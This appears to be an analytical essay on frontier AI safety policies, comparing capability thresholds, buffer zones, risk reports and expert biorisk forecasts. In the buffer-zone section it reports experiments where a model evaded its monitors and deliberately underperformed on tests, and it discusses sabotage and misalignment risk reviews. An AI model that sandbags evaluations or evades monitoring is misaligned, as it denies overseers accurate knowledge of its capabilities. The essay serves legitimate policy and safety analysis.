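Google DeepMind has only two TCLs so far, one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and one for stealth and situational awareness (a model's abilities to evade oversight and to understand its own circumstances). It may add more, but it currently has none for cyberattacks or harmful manipulation. In those areas, it still automatically accepts any model below the CCL.

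It is also unclear how far the new TCL for weapons is below the CCL. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a personal view of the update by a member of the AI governance research organisation GovAI, points out that both levels concern models that could enable people with low to medium resources to pose a material risk of an attack. They differ only in that the TCL applies to "significant" harm and the CCL to "severe" harm, and Google DeepMind doesn't explain how to tell these apart in practice.

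If severe harm means thousands of deaths and significant harm means dozens, the TCL would require safeguards for a model that could help with a small attack but not a large one. It might not cover a model that takes a beginner most of the way to a mass-casualty weapon but can't help with the last step, because that model might not materially help with any attack. If "severe" and "significant" mean nearly the same thing, the TCL adds very little. In the worked example, a second step cut the peak risk by about two thirds, but that step was halfway between the thresholds and added half of the new protection.

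OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* also covers much smaller events, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. But both documents set the same threshold for biology, so OpenAI has not set an earlier one to account for the smaller events.

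The GovAI member had a similar complaint about the TCL for stealth. A model reaches it when Google DeepMind can't rule out that the model could significantly undermine human control, but the framework doesn't specify which tests would determine this. The GovAI member still called TCLs good practice and suggested that other companies consider something similar.

### Why Anthropic moved from levels to arguments

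Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Its recommendations for the industry still list capability thresholds, but instead of fixed safeguards they call for "a strong argument" that the model will not make a catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic explained that AI was developing too quickly for it to specify in advance which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold, or which safeguards would be enough.

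That same month, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research. But it acknowledged that this was becoming harder to rule out and required more subjective judgment than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage people's work, even though its policy required such an analysis only above the threshold.

Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on all its publicly deployed models and some that it uses only internally. For each type of threat, it analyses the risk that remains after safeguards. It then assesses the overall risk and explains whether the benefits justify it. The reports cover models even if they have not reached a threshold, which the simplest if-then policy would not require.

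Anthropic's policy doesn't limit how much risk a report may find. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. The policy requires an outside review only if the report is significantly redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research, or if Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, asks for one. Anthropic can therefore publish a report on less capable models without outside review unless the Trust requests it. Anthropic acknowledges that companies may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

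Arguments have the advantage that they can become more demanding as the risk grows. For AI systems that could carry out sabotage, Anthropic expects a developer's first argument to be fairly simple and rely heavily on what the system can't do. Once that argument becomes hard to defend, the developer would probably have to add monitoring, limits on what the system can access, and evidence that it is not inclined to deceive people. In Kolber's terms, this is a smoother rule than a single jump from ASL-2 to ASL-3.

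A model reaches Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if progress in AI doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automation. In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that it would not consider the threshold crossed if AI tools made progress dramatically faster than it would be without them, but other factors slowed it enough to keep the overall pace the same. AI could therefore do a large share of the company's research while remaining below this threshold, although the separate recommendations on sabotage might already apply.

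In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic suggests that "it may be sensible to add earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds" with less demanding versions of the same safeguards. In March 2025 it had an earlier threshold, for models that could fully automate entry-level AI research, but its current list of thresholds doesn't include it.

### The developers' case for a gap

Developers argue that safeguards should be proportionate to risk. Anthropic wants risk governance to be "proportional, iterative, and exportable", and Google DeepMind wants mitigations that balance safety with innovation. Safeguards can be expensive. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%. A company that ran such monitoring on every model would spend a lot protecting against models that posed little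 danger.

But proportionality is a poor defence of a wide gap, because in the worked example risk grows 16-fold while the safeguards stay the same. A developer that took the principle seriously would add some protection as risk rises towards the threshold. Google DeepMind has done so with its TCLs, and Anthropic has raised the possibility.

The better argument against adding many closely spaced thresholds is that each one needs its own tests. Anthropic had promised a full assessment every three months, but in the first year of its policy it found that its teams were rushing through evaluations when they could have been improving them. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months. A developer with ten thresholds in biology might likewise test for all of them badly. This is a reason to be wary of adding many thresholds, but only a weak reason not to add one.

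Developers also worry about blocking legitimate users. Knowledge that helps make a pathogen more dangerous can also help make a vaccine, so a classifier strict enough to stop an attacker will sometimes block a vaccine researcher. Anthropic's ASL-3 plans let vetted users bypass some of the classifiers, which suggests that this is a real problem. Blocking legitimate users would be harder to justify for a model that could give an attacker only slight help.

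The objection applies mainly to safeguards that refuse requests, though. Securing a model's weights more strongly doesn't block any requests, and neither does reviewing conversations afterwards, although users may dislike the loss of privacy from review. OpenAI emphasised in 2025 that safeguards can take many forms and that reducing risk generally doesn't require reducing capability. A developer could therefore add these less disruptive safeguards below a threshold and keep the strict classifiers for models above it.

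The remaining argument is that nobody can specify safeguards far in advance. In 2023, Anthropic compared its task to "building the airplane while flying it". Google DeepMind may wait until a model reaches a threshold before choosing specific mitigations, because it can't always anticipate what models beyond the current frontier will need.

This argument is convincing for distant thresholds but less so for the next one. Anthropic described its ASL-3 safeguards in October 2024, seven months before it first released a model under them, and many of the security measures were already in place. By then it knew what it wanted to build and still had to finish and test it. A company could put each part into use as it became ready.

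A developer that waits to specify safeguards may also reach a threshold before its rules are ready, as OpenAI did. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 rewrite, noted that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to Critical capability. The framework called for a halt in development until it had done so. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded in August that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It tightened security and paused any internal work on the model that did not yet meet the new requirements. Less than two weeks later, Constantin reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold. OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten framework yet.

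### Proposals for shared levels

Each company currently chooses its own thresholds and judges its own models against them. Several proposals from 2026 would assign part of this work to someone else.

OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (June 2026) proposes a US national framework that builds on the consensus emerging in state laws. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would be the main federal institution.

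In July, Anthropic recommended that third parties decide which developers have to provide risk analyses and whether their arguments for safety are adequate. If governments take on this role, Anthropic wants them to harmonise their standards of evidence so that countries don't compete by being lenient. Until then, auditors and standards bodies could review companies that volunteer. Under this proposal, companies might use different safeguards at the same level of capability, but they would no longer be the only judges of whether their safeguards were good enough.

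In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. The requirement would depend on the type of training, so it would also apply between capability thresholds. Ideally the documentation would be a full safety case, but OpenAI treats this as a long-term goal because each new level of capability adds complexity that makes AI harder to assess than an aircraft or a nuclear plant. OpenAI is working on a framework to codify these practices.

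Governments have already set some common levels, but mostly for computing power or the size of a disaster. For example, the figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* come from California's law. Such figures determine which disasters a company has to consider, but not how likely a disaster may become before the company has to add safeguards. Two companies can therefore use the same definition of catastrophe and accept very different risks.

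A shared capability threshold would at least stop companies from gaining an advantage by setting theirs higher than everyone else's. Google DeepMind argues that some safeguards lose much of their value to society unless all the relevant companies adopt them, and an attacker can choose the least protected model. But every company could still release models that fall just below a shared threshold. If ten companies each did so, an attacker would have ten sets of baseline safeguards to try. A regulator would therefore have reason to set a shared threshold lower than a company would if it considered only its own model.

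## Buffer zones and how they worked in real threshold decisions

Developers know that their tests miss things and that models improve between tests, so they usually try to act before a model reaches a capability threshold. The margin they leave below the threshold is a buffer zone. A developer can test often enough to catch a model before it crosses the threshold, set a lower alert threshold that prompts a closer look, or apply the next safeguards early.

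Only early safeguards lower gap risk directly. A developer that tests its model every week will know how dangerous the model is, but the model stays just as dangerous until someone strengthens its safeguards. Testing and alerts give developers time to prepare and make it less likely that they will release a model above the threshold without the safeguards it needs.

### What the policies require

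Anthropic built a buffer into its first policy, in 2023. The policy measured progress in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power a developer would have needed to train a model without any improvements in training methods. If better methods make training twice as efficient, a developer that uses the same chips for the same time gets twice the effective compute.

Anthropic aimed to have its ASL-3 tests trigger at about one sixth of the effective compute a model would need to reach the real threshold. It promised to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools.

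Anthropic made the buffer larger than the testing interval to leave some margin for training to continue safely during the tests. A model that only just fails to trigger the tests could have four times as much effective compute by the next test, which leaves a factor of only 1.5 before the threshold.

If a test triggered, Anthropic had to have ASL-3 security in place before it continued training, so on paper the 2023 buffer brought safeguards forward. But Anthropic could also conclude that a test was too cautious, write a new one and continue training.

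When Anthropic later extended the three-month interval to six, it kept the fourfold trigger. It counted improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation in months because it had no way to measure them more precisely. Testing could take about another month. Under the May 2025 version of its policy, the company then had to show that the model was "sufficiently below" the threshold or act as though the model had crossed it.

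The 2025 policy also covered models that tested just below the threshold. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training until the ASL-3 safeguards were ready. That would slow the next model, but the existing one could stay on ASL-2 safeguards.

Google DeepMind sets its alert thresholds to flag a model that might reach a Critical Capability Level (CCL) before the next full assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company assesses how close it is to the CCL and draws up a response plan. Most plans focus on the same kinds of mitigation that a CCL calls for, so an alert can lead to safeguards before the model reaches the CCL. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the CCL, and Google DeepMind responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on mitigations.

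Google DeepMind may also move an alert threshold to keep the buffer at an appropriate size if it judges that a model's risk is acceptable and that the model is still far from the CCL. If rapid progress makes the buffer too small, it may adjust the threshold or test more often. Some flexibility is sensible because a warning is no longer useful if every new model sets it off. But a company that wants to release a model soon has a reason to decide that its warning was too sensitive, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the company was right.

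The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires signatories to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for improvements in a model's capabilities after the assessment, for tests that miss some of what the model can do, and for people who get round the safeguards. If a model's measured risk is slightly below the unacceptable level, the risk could therefore still be judged unacceptable. The code says the margin must be appropriate to the risk but doesn't specify a size, so two signatories could use very different margins.

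### How testing delays use up a buffer

In the worked example, where risk doubles every six months, applying the first new safeguards six months early lowers the first peak from 0.16% a year to 0.08%. It does not lower the second peak of 0.256%, which depends on when the second set is applied, so the developer has to be early every time.

Halving the peak also requires the developer to notice immediately when a model reaches the early line. If the developer tests every six months, a model could reach that line the day after one test and be at the original threshold by the next test. The table shows the highest annual risk for different buffers and delays. A seven-month delay represents six months between tests plus a month of testing.

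| Delay before safeguards start | No buffer | Six-month buffer | Twelve-month buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.04% |
| Three months | 0.23% | 0.11% | 0.06% |
| Six months | 0.32% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Seven months | 0.36% | 0.18% | 0.09% |

In the worst case, a six-month testing interval uses up an entire six-month buffer, and one more month of delay takes the model past the threshold. If models reach the start of the buffer at random times between tests, the average delay from a six-month interval is three months, and it may be shorter for a company that tests every new model before release.

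Faster progress makes a fixed testing interval riskier. Suppose the developer sets its early line one doubling of risk below the threshold, and risk starts doubling every three months. The buffer lasts only three months, and a six-month delay after crossing the early line would let risk reach 0.32%, twice the level at the threshold. Anthropic's rule of testing after every fourfold increase in effective compute reduces this risk, because faster progress brings the next test forward.

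### Errors in the tests

Even a well-timed test gives only an estimate of risk. Suppose test errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one doubling of risk, so that about two thirds of estimates are within a factor of two of the truth. A model the developer judges to be one doubling below the threshold then has about a 16% chance of being over it. At two doublings the chance is about 2%, and at three it is about 0.1%. In the worked example, three doublings take 18 months, which is most of the interval between one threshold and the next.

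The chance that a model is over at least one threshold grows with the number of dangers a developer tests for. If the model appears to be two doublings below the threshold in each of five areas, and the errors are independent, that chance is about 11%.

This calculation assumes that tests overstate and understate risk equally often. Tests can overstate risk when, for instance, a simulated network has no defenders, and understate it when testers miss a technique that would have brought out more of the model's ability. If tests understate risk by one doubling on average, a model that appears to be one doubling below the threshold has an even chance of being over it.

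Tests can also be too easy to show where a model's abilities end, and then a developer can't work out the size of its buffer from a test score alone. METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks before its release. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR could not put an upper limit on its capabilities. METR still thought the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this partly on weaknesses it had seen, such as poor choices about which measures of success to focus on, and partly on the trend in earlier models and information from Anthropic.

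A model might also hide what it can do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes experiments in which OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, and Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught. OpenAI otherwise found Astra less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to break security restrictions, so the experiments don't show that Astra tends to underperform deliberately. But if a model did this unprompted, its scores would be too low by an unknown amount, and no buffer based on ordinary test error would account for that.

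### Gains after the test

People keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its developer has tested it. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Tom Davidson, Jean-Stanislas Denain and colleagues estimated how much training compute it would take to match the benchmark gains from techniques such as better prompting and giving a model access to tools. Most of the techniques improved results as much as using more than five times the training compute would have, and some as much as using more than 20 times.

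Anthropic's sixfold buffer is measured in nearly the same units, so a single technique worth a factor of five would use up most of it. If a model had already passed the warning line by a factor of four, only a factor of 1.5 would be left, and the same technique would take the model well past the threshold.

The comparison probably makes the buffer look worse than it was. Anthropic promised to test with close to the best techniques it knew, so the buffer would only need to cover techniques discovered later. The gains also vary a lot by task, and a technique that helps a model with mathematics may do little for someone trying to grow a pathogen. Still, raising the token limit in AISI's simulated attacks brought a large gain and took no technical skill.

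In 2024, Anthropic's teams informally estimated how much Claude 3 Opus would gain from three more months of elicitation, without any more pretraining. They gave the model about a 30% chance of reaching the warning line for autonomy, a 30% chance of reaching at least one for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and a 5% chance for cyberattacks. These lines were well below the real thresholds, and Anthropic was still revising them, so the forecasts aren't estimates of the chance that the model would become dangerous. They do suggest that three months of elicitation could use up a noticeable part of a buffer.

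Google DeepMind notes that outsiders may put far more effort into eliciting a model's abilities than its developer puts into assessing the risk, and it treats this as a reason for cautious tests. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect anyone to put in much more effort than it does.

If a developer discovers late that a model has crossed a threshold, it can withdraw the model or add safeguards. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for the company to stop offering a model to new customers if it turned out that the model could pass the ASL-3 tests. Restricting access wouldn't help if someone had already stolen the weights.

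### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

In February 2025, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7 under ASL-2 safeguards and said there was a substantial probability that its next model would need ASL-3. Sonnet 3.7 therefore nearly fit the definition of a gap-risk model, since Anthropic thought it was below the threshold but perhaps only one release away. Anthropic used the warning to finish its ASL-3 safeguards but didn't apply them to Sonnet 3.7.

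Claude Opus 4 followed in May. Its responses showed more knowledge of weapons than those of earlier models, and people in a controlled trial wrote better plans for acquiring biological weapons when they used it. Anthropic had clearly ruled out that any previous model was over the threshold, but it could not do this for Opus 4. Under its policy, that was enough to require ASL-3 safeguards, even though Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 was over the threshold.

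The new safeguards against misuse were narrow. Real-time classifiers blocked help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Anthropic expected them to affect few ordinary users. It also put more than 100 security controls in place. One limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights, which makes theft slower and easier to notice because the files are large. The policy did not require ASL-3 security to protect against employees who could get access to the systems that process the weights.

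Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the safeguards if further study showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. On the same day, it released a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, under ASL-2.

OpenAI made a similar decision about biology two months later, in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and use a computer to carry out tasks. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as High capability as a precaution. It trained the model to refuse more requests that could help with a weapon, and added classifiers and a reasoning model to monitor conversations about biology. In June, as its models approached High capability, OpenAI had set out how it would strengthen safeguards, expand testing and add security controls.

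It was unclear from the evidence at the time whether Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent had crossed their thresholds. If they hadn't, both companies applied safeguards early and reduced gap risk; otherwise, they applied them when the rules required. The companies could act promptly in either case because they had started preparing months before.

### OpenAI's decision on Astra

Astra was a harder case because OpenAI's Critical threshold also applies during development. A model reaches the threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

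On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability after tests showed large gains in coding and cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI moved work on Astra into more isolated environments and added encryption and other protection for the weights.

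OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. Previously, it had required monitoring only for training and evaluations. If the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra projects were still on hold.

By 1 September, OpenAI had enough evidence to say that Astra met the threshold. Astra had scored perfectly on a benchmark for exploiting known flaws, but OpenAI was concerned that Astra's training data might have included the answers. OpenAI then built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google Chrome. On that test, Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and exploited two previously unknown flaws. In separate expert-led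 tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after its first announcement. Before the release, OpenAI trained the model to refuse more cyber requests. In the company's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also planned to limit the most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers at first.

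The precautionary decision brought safeguards forward by 25 days compared with waiting for confirmation. But Astra may well have had Critical capability before 7 August, in which case OpenAI had been developing a Critical model with safeguards designed for a less capable one. A buffer would have prevented this only if an earlier version of Astra had triggered it.

The threshold does not explain the whole slowdown, either. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, and it says that incident led to many of its new controls.

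### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

Anthropic's Risk Reports have let outsiders examine the company's judgments about models near a threshold. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable model causing catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found this conclusion inadequately supported. Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could automate it fully, which is a form of gap risk.

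Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* covered models including Mythos 5 and an unreleased one. In assessing whether a model might pursue harmful goals of its own, the report first claimed that the models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic acknowledged that these capabilities might be stronger than it believed and might change suddenly as models grow.

Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, reviewed this part in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Their best guess was also that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect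 a higher risk. Their review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions.

If risk is low mainly because models have limited capability, it will rise as they improve unless safeguards improve too. In that case, very little prevents a model just below a threshold from causing harm except what it still can't do. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public report also led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

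In November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), based on much greater access to Anthropic's data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI research.

Readers can't easily judge this themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors speed up their work. METR and Anthropic researchers were also unsure how to interpret much of the evidence. A warning line is less useful if experts with access to the company's data can't agree on whether a model has crossed it.

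### A lower threshold still has a gap

A buffer with early safeguards works like a lower threshold. In the worked example, applying the safeguards six months early lowers the threshold from 0.16% to 0.08%. A model at 0.079% still gets no new protection, and risk still climbs to a peak and then drops. Halving the implied risk tolerance is a real improvement, but the developer could have done the same by setting a lower threshold.

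The rule Anthropic applied to Opus 4 is slightly different because the buffer grows with the developer's uncertainty. Suppose a company adds safeguards unless it is about 98% sure that a model is below the threshold. With a test error of one doubling, it has to act two doublings early, when its best estimate of the risk is 0.04%. If better tests halve the error, it can wait until its best estimate is 0.08%. The chance of accidentally crossing the threshold is the same, but the company accepts twice as much risk from a typical model just below the point where it acts. Better tests therefore don't lower gap risk under this rule unless the company keeps its old buffer. The companies haven't said how sure they need to be, so outsiders can't work out how early the rule makes them act.

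A developer can narrow the gap further by spreading safeguards across the buffer. The two-step schedule in the worked example peaks at 0.051%, compared with 0.08% if all of the new protection arrives six months early. Anthropic's May 2025 policy took a similar approach to AI research, with a checkpoint well before the threshold for models that could do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Anthropic aimed to meet the ASL-3 security standard, or be close to it, by the time a model reached that checkpoint.

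## Estimates from risk models and expert forecasts

A developer can't choose a sensible buffer without some idea of how fast risk rises as a model approaches a threshold. The worked example assumed, for illustration, that risk doubles every six months. Since 2025, researchers have tried to estimate real figures, mostly for biological weapons and cyberattacks, by building risk models and surveying experts. They mainly studied what happens once a model reaches a worrying capability, but their estimates also provide some evidence about models that fall short of it.

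### Attempts, success and harm

Most risk models for misuse multiply three estimates: how many attacks people attempt each year, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much harm a successful attack does. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses this formula for cyber and biological attacks. With 1,000 attempts a year, a 1% chance of success and $2 million of damage per success, the expected loss is $20 million a year.

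Because the factors multiply, AI that doubles one of them doubles the expected harm, and AI that doubles all three makes it eight times as large. The chance of success is usually also a product of several probabilities, as in the ten-step attack. In biology, some steps involve physical obstacles that AI affects less, although *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* expects automated laboratories and DNA synthesis to turn some of these obstacles into information problems.

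Estimating the values in the formula is much harder than writing it. For biology, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* gives no values for the number of attempts or the harm, so it can't be used to calculate expected casualties. When there are few past cases to count, researchers have to ask experts for best guesses. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does this for nuclear power plants.

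### A lone attacker with a known virus

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates every factor for one scenario, in which one to five people build and release a known virus, causing an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. Righetti chose these attackers partly because they are among the least likely to succeed today, so AI could make a large difference to them. The scenario leaves out states and better-funded groups, so the total biological risk could be higher.

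In this model, AI crosses a threshold when two trials show that it helps science and engineering graduates with dangerous tasks. In one, AI raises the share of graduates who can make an influenza virus in a laboratory by 10 percentage points. In the other, it helps such graduates write an attack plan that a panel of national security judges considers satisfactory. The table shows Righetti's inputs before and after AI crosses the threshold, without any new safeguards. The bottom row is the product of the inputs in each column.

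| | Laboratory biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Could also get materials, avoid detection and release it | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
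| Expected releases per year | 0.0060 → 0.0121 | 0.0016 → 0.0343 | 0.0005 → 0.0104 |

The three groups together produce about 0.008 releases a year before AI crosses the threshold, or roughly one every 120 years. Righetti gives a released virus a 20% chance of starting an epidemic, which makes the annual chance of an epidemic about 0.16%. At the threshold, the same calculation gives 1.1%. Righetti's own simulations, which draw each input from a range of plausible values, give 0.15% and 1.05%. Expected deaths rise from about 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

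Righetti's estimates are very uncertain. The 90% range is 0.02% to 1.4% a year before the threshold and 0.15% to 12.75% at it, so the two ranges overlap. There is good data for some inputs, such as the number of graduates, but very little for others, especially the share of people who would try. The 20% chance of an epidemic is based on a 40% chance that at least one known virus design could cause one, a 50% chance that the attacker picks such a design and an 80% chance that it then spreads. When Righetti surveyed people about whether such a design exists, their answers tended to cluster at opposite ends of the scale.

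Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) reviewed the work and gave their own estimates. Their median was 0.1% a year before the threshold and 0.6% at it. Estimates at the threshold ranged from 0.1% to 3.3%. The reviewers had first read a draft of Righetti's reasoning, which may have pulled their estimates towards Righetti's.

### Just short of that threshold

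Righetti estimated the risk without the new capabilities and at the threshold, but not in between. A rough way to estimate the intermediate risk is to assume that each input that differs between those two points changes linearly from one to the other.

| Progress towards the threshold | Graduates who could make the virus | Annual chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.16% |
| A quarter | 3.5% | 0.33% |
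| Half | 6% | 0.55% |
| Nine tenths | 10% | 1.00% |
| All | 11% | 1.14% |

A model nine tenths of the way to the threshold has already added about 86% of the extra risk that a model at the threshold would add. A model halfway there has added only about 40%, because people's ability and their willingness to try increase together, and the risk depends on the product of the two. The threshold of 10 percentage points is a round number that a trial could detect, and the risk does not jump at that point.

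Willingness could matter as much as skill. When Righetti raised the graduates' laboratory success rate to 10% and changed nothing else, expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year. Also raising the share who would attempt an attack to one in a million took expected deaths above 100,000. A capability test can't measure whether more people would attempt an attack because they had heard that AI made it easier.

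The inputs also show that a threshold based on novices could miss some of the risk. Before AI crosses the threshold, biology PhDs account for about three quarters of the modeled risk, because they are much more likely to succeed than anyone else. If an AI model doubled their chance of success in the laboratory from 20% to 40% but helped nobody else, the annual chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.16% to 0.28%. Such an AI model could stay below OpenAI's High threshold, which concerns novices.

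### Forecasts at a named capability

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the final risk directly. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then estimated it again under thirteen assumptions about what AI could do.

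The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The superforecasters gave similar answers. Most participants didn't expect AI to reach that level until after 2030. The researchers then gave the test to teams of virologists and found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched the best team by April 2025.

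That makes o3 a useful test case for gap risk. OpenAI had not classed it as High capability in biology, but was warning that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. If the experts' forecast applied directly to o3, a model just below the threshold would have raised the annual risk by 1.2 percentage points, to five times the baseline.

There are good reasons to doubt that reading. The survey asked about risk in 2028 if AI passed the test in early 2026. Experts would expect an AI that good in 2026 to be followed by much better models within two years, so part of the 1.5% probably reflects those later models. They may also have treated the virology test as a sign of broader laboratory ability that o3 did not have. When the institute surveyed a different group of forecasters later in 2025, after o3 had matched the virologists, their median for 2028 was still 0.3%.

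The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. The institute's memo on the same study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, adds that the 0.4% estimate also assumed the most advanced models were closed, meaning that the public could not download their weights.

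On these figures, the safeguards remove about 90% of the risk that AI had added. Developers aren't responsible for all of that reduction, since DNA screening depends on governments and suppliers. But the forecast suggests that experts see a large difference between a dangerous model with strong safeguards and the same model without them.

### Three points on a slope

The institute's later survey comes closest to measuring how risk rises between thresholds. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters about a trial in which novices attempted three laboratory tasks involved in building a virus. The forecasters estimated the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, given different results from a hypothetical repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer AI models.

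| Novices with AI who complete all three tasks | Median chance of a large outbreak in 2028 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

The risk rises at a nearly constant rate of about 0.02 percentage points for each extra percentage point of novices who succeed. Forecasters expected a model that 25% of novices succeed with to add 40% of the risk that a model at 50% would add, so they did not believe that AI becomes dangerous only once it passes some critical level. A developer that set its threshold at 50% would leave a lot of risk below it.

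The slope is much gentler than Righetti's, where a rise of 10 percentage points in graduates' success, together with better attack plans, adds about 0.9 percentage points of annual risk. At the forecasters' rate, the same rise in novices' success would add only 0.2 percentage points. The comparison isn't exact, because the three tasks are easier than making influenza from start to finish and the survey counted only larger outbreaks. But Williams and colleagues' experts did consider people making influenza, and they also expected about 0.02 percentage points of extra risk for each percentage point of non-experts who could do it. Much of the difference comes from Righetti's assumptions that AI also helps PhDs and persuades more people to try.

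The forecasters did not expect novices to improve quickly. In the real trial in 2025, AI gave novices no measurable advantage. After learning this, the median forecaster expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. If the slope is right, an 11% success rate would put the risk at about 0.4% a year.

Their predictions deserve some caution, though. Before seeing the results of the real trial, the median forecaster expected 27% of novices with AI to succeed, about five times the actual figure. In the institute's earlier study, by contrast, experts had expected AI to take years longer than it did to match virologists on a written test. Together these errors suggest that experts underestimated how fast AI's knowledge would improve and overestimated how much it would help a beginner in the lab.

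### Disputes over the baseline

All these estimates start from the risk without further AI progress, and experts disagree greatly about that risk. In Parry and colleagues' first survey, the median estimate was 0.3%, but a quarter of forecasters gave 0.005% or less and another quarter gave 1% or more, so even the middle half of the answers spans a factor of 200. A forecaster who starts at 0.005% could believe that AI will multiply the risk by ten and still expect less than one outbreak in a thousand years.

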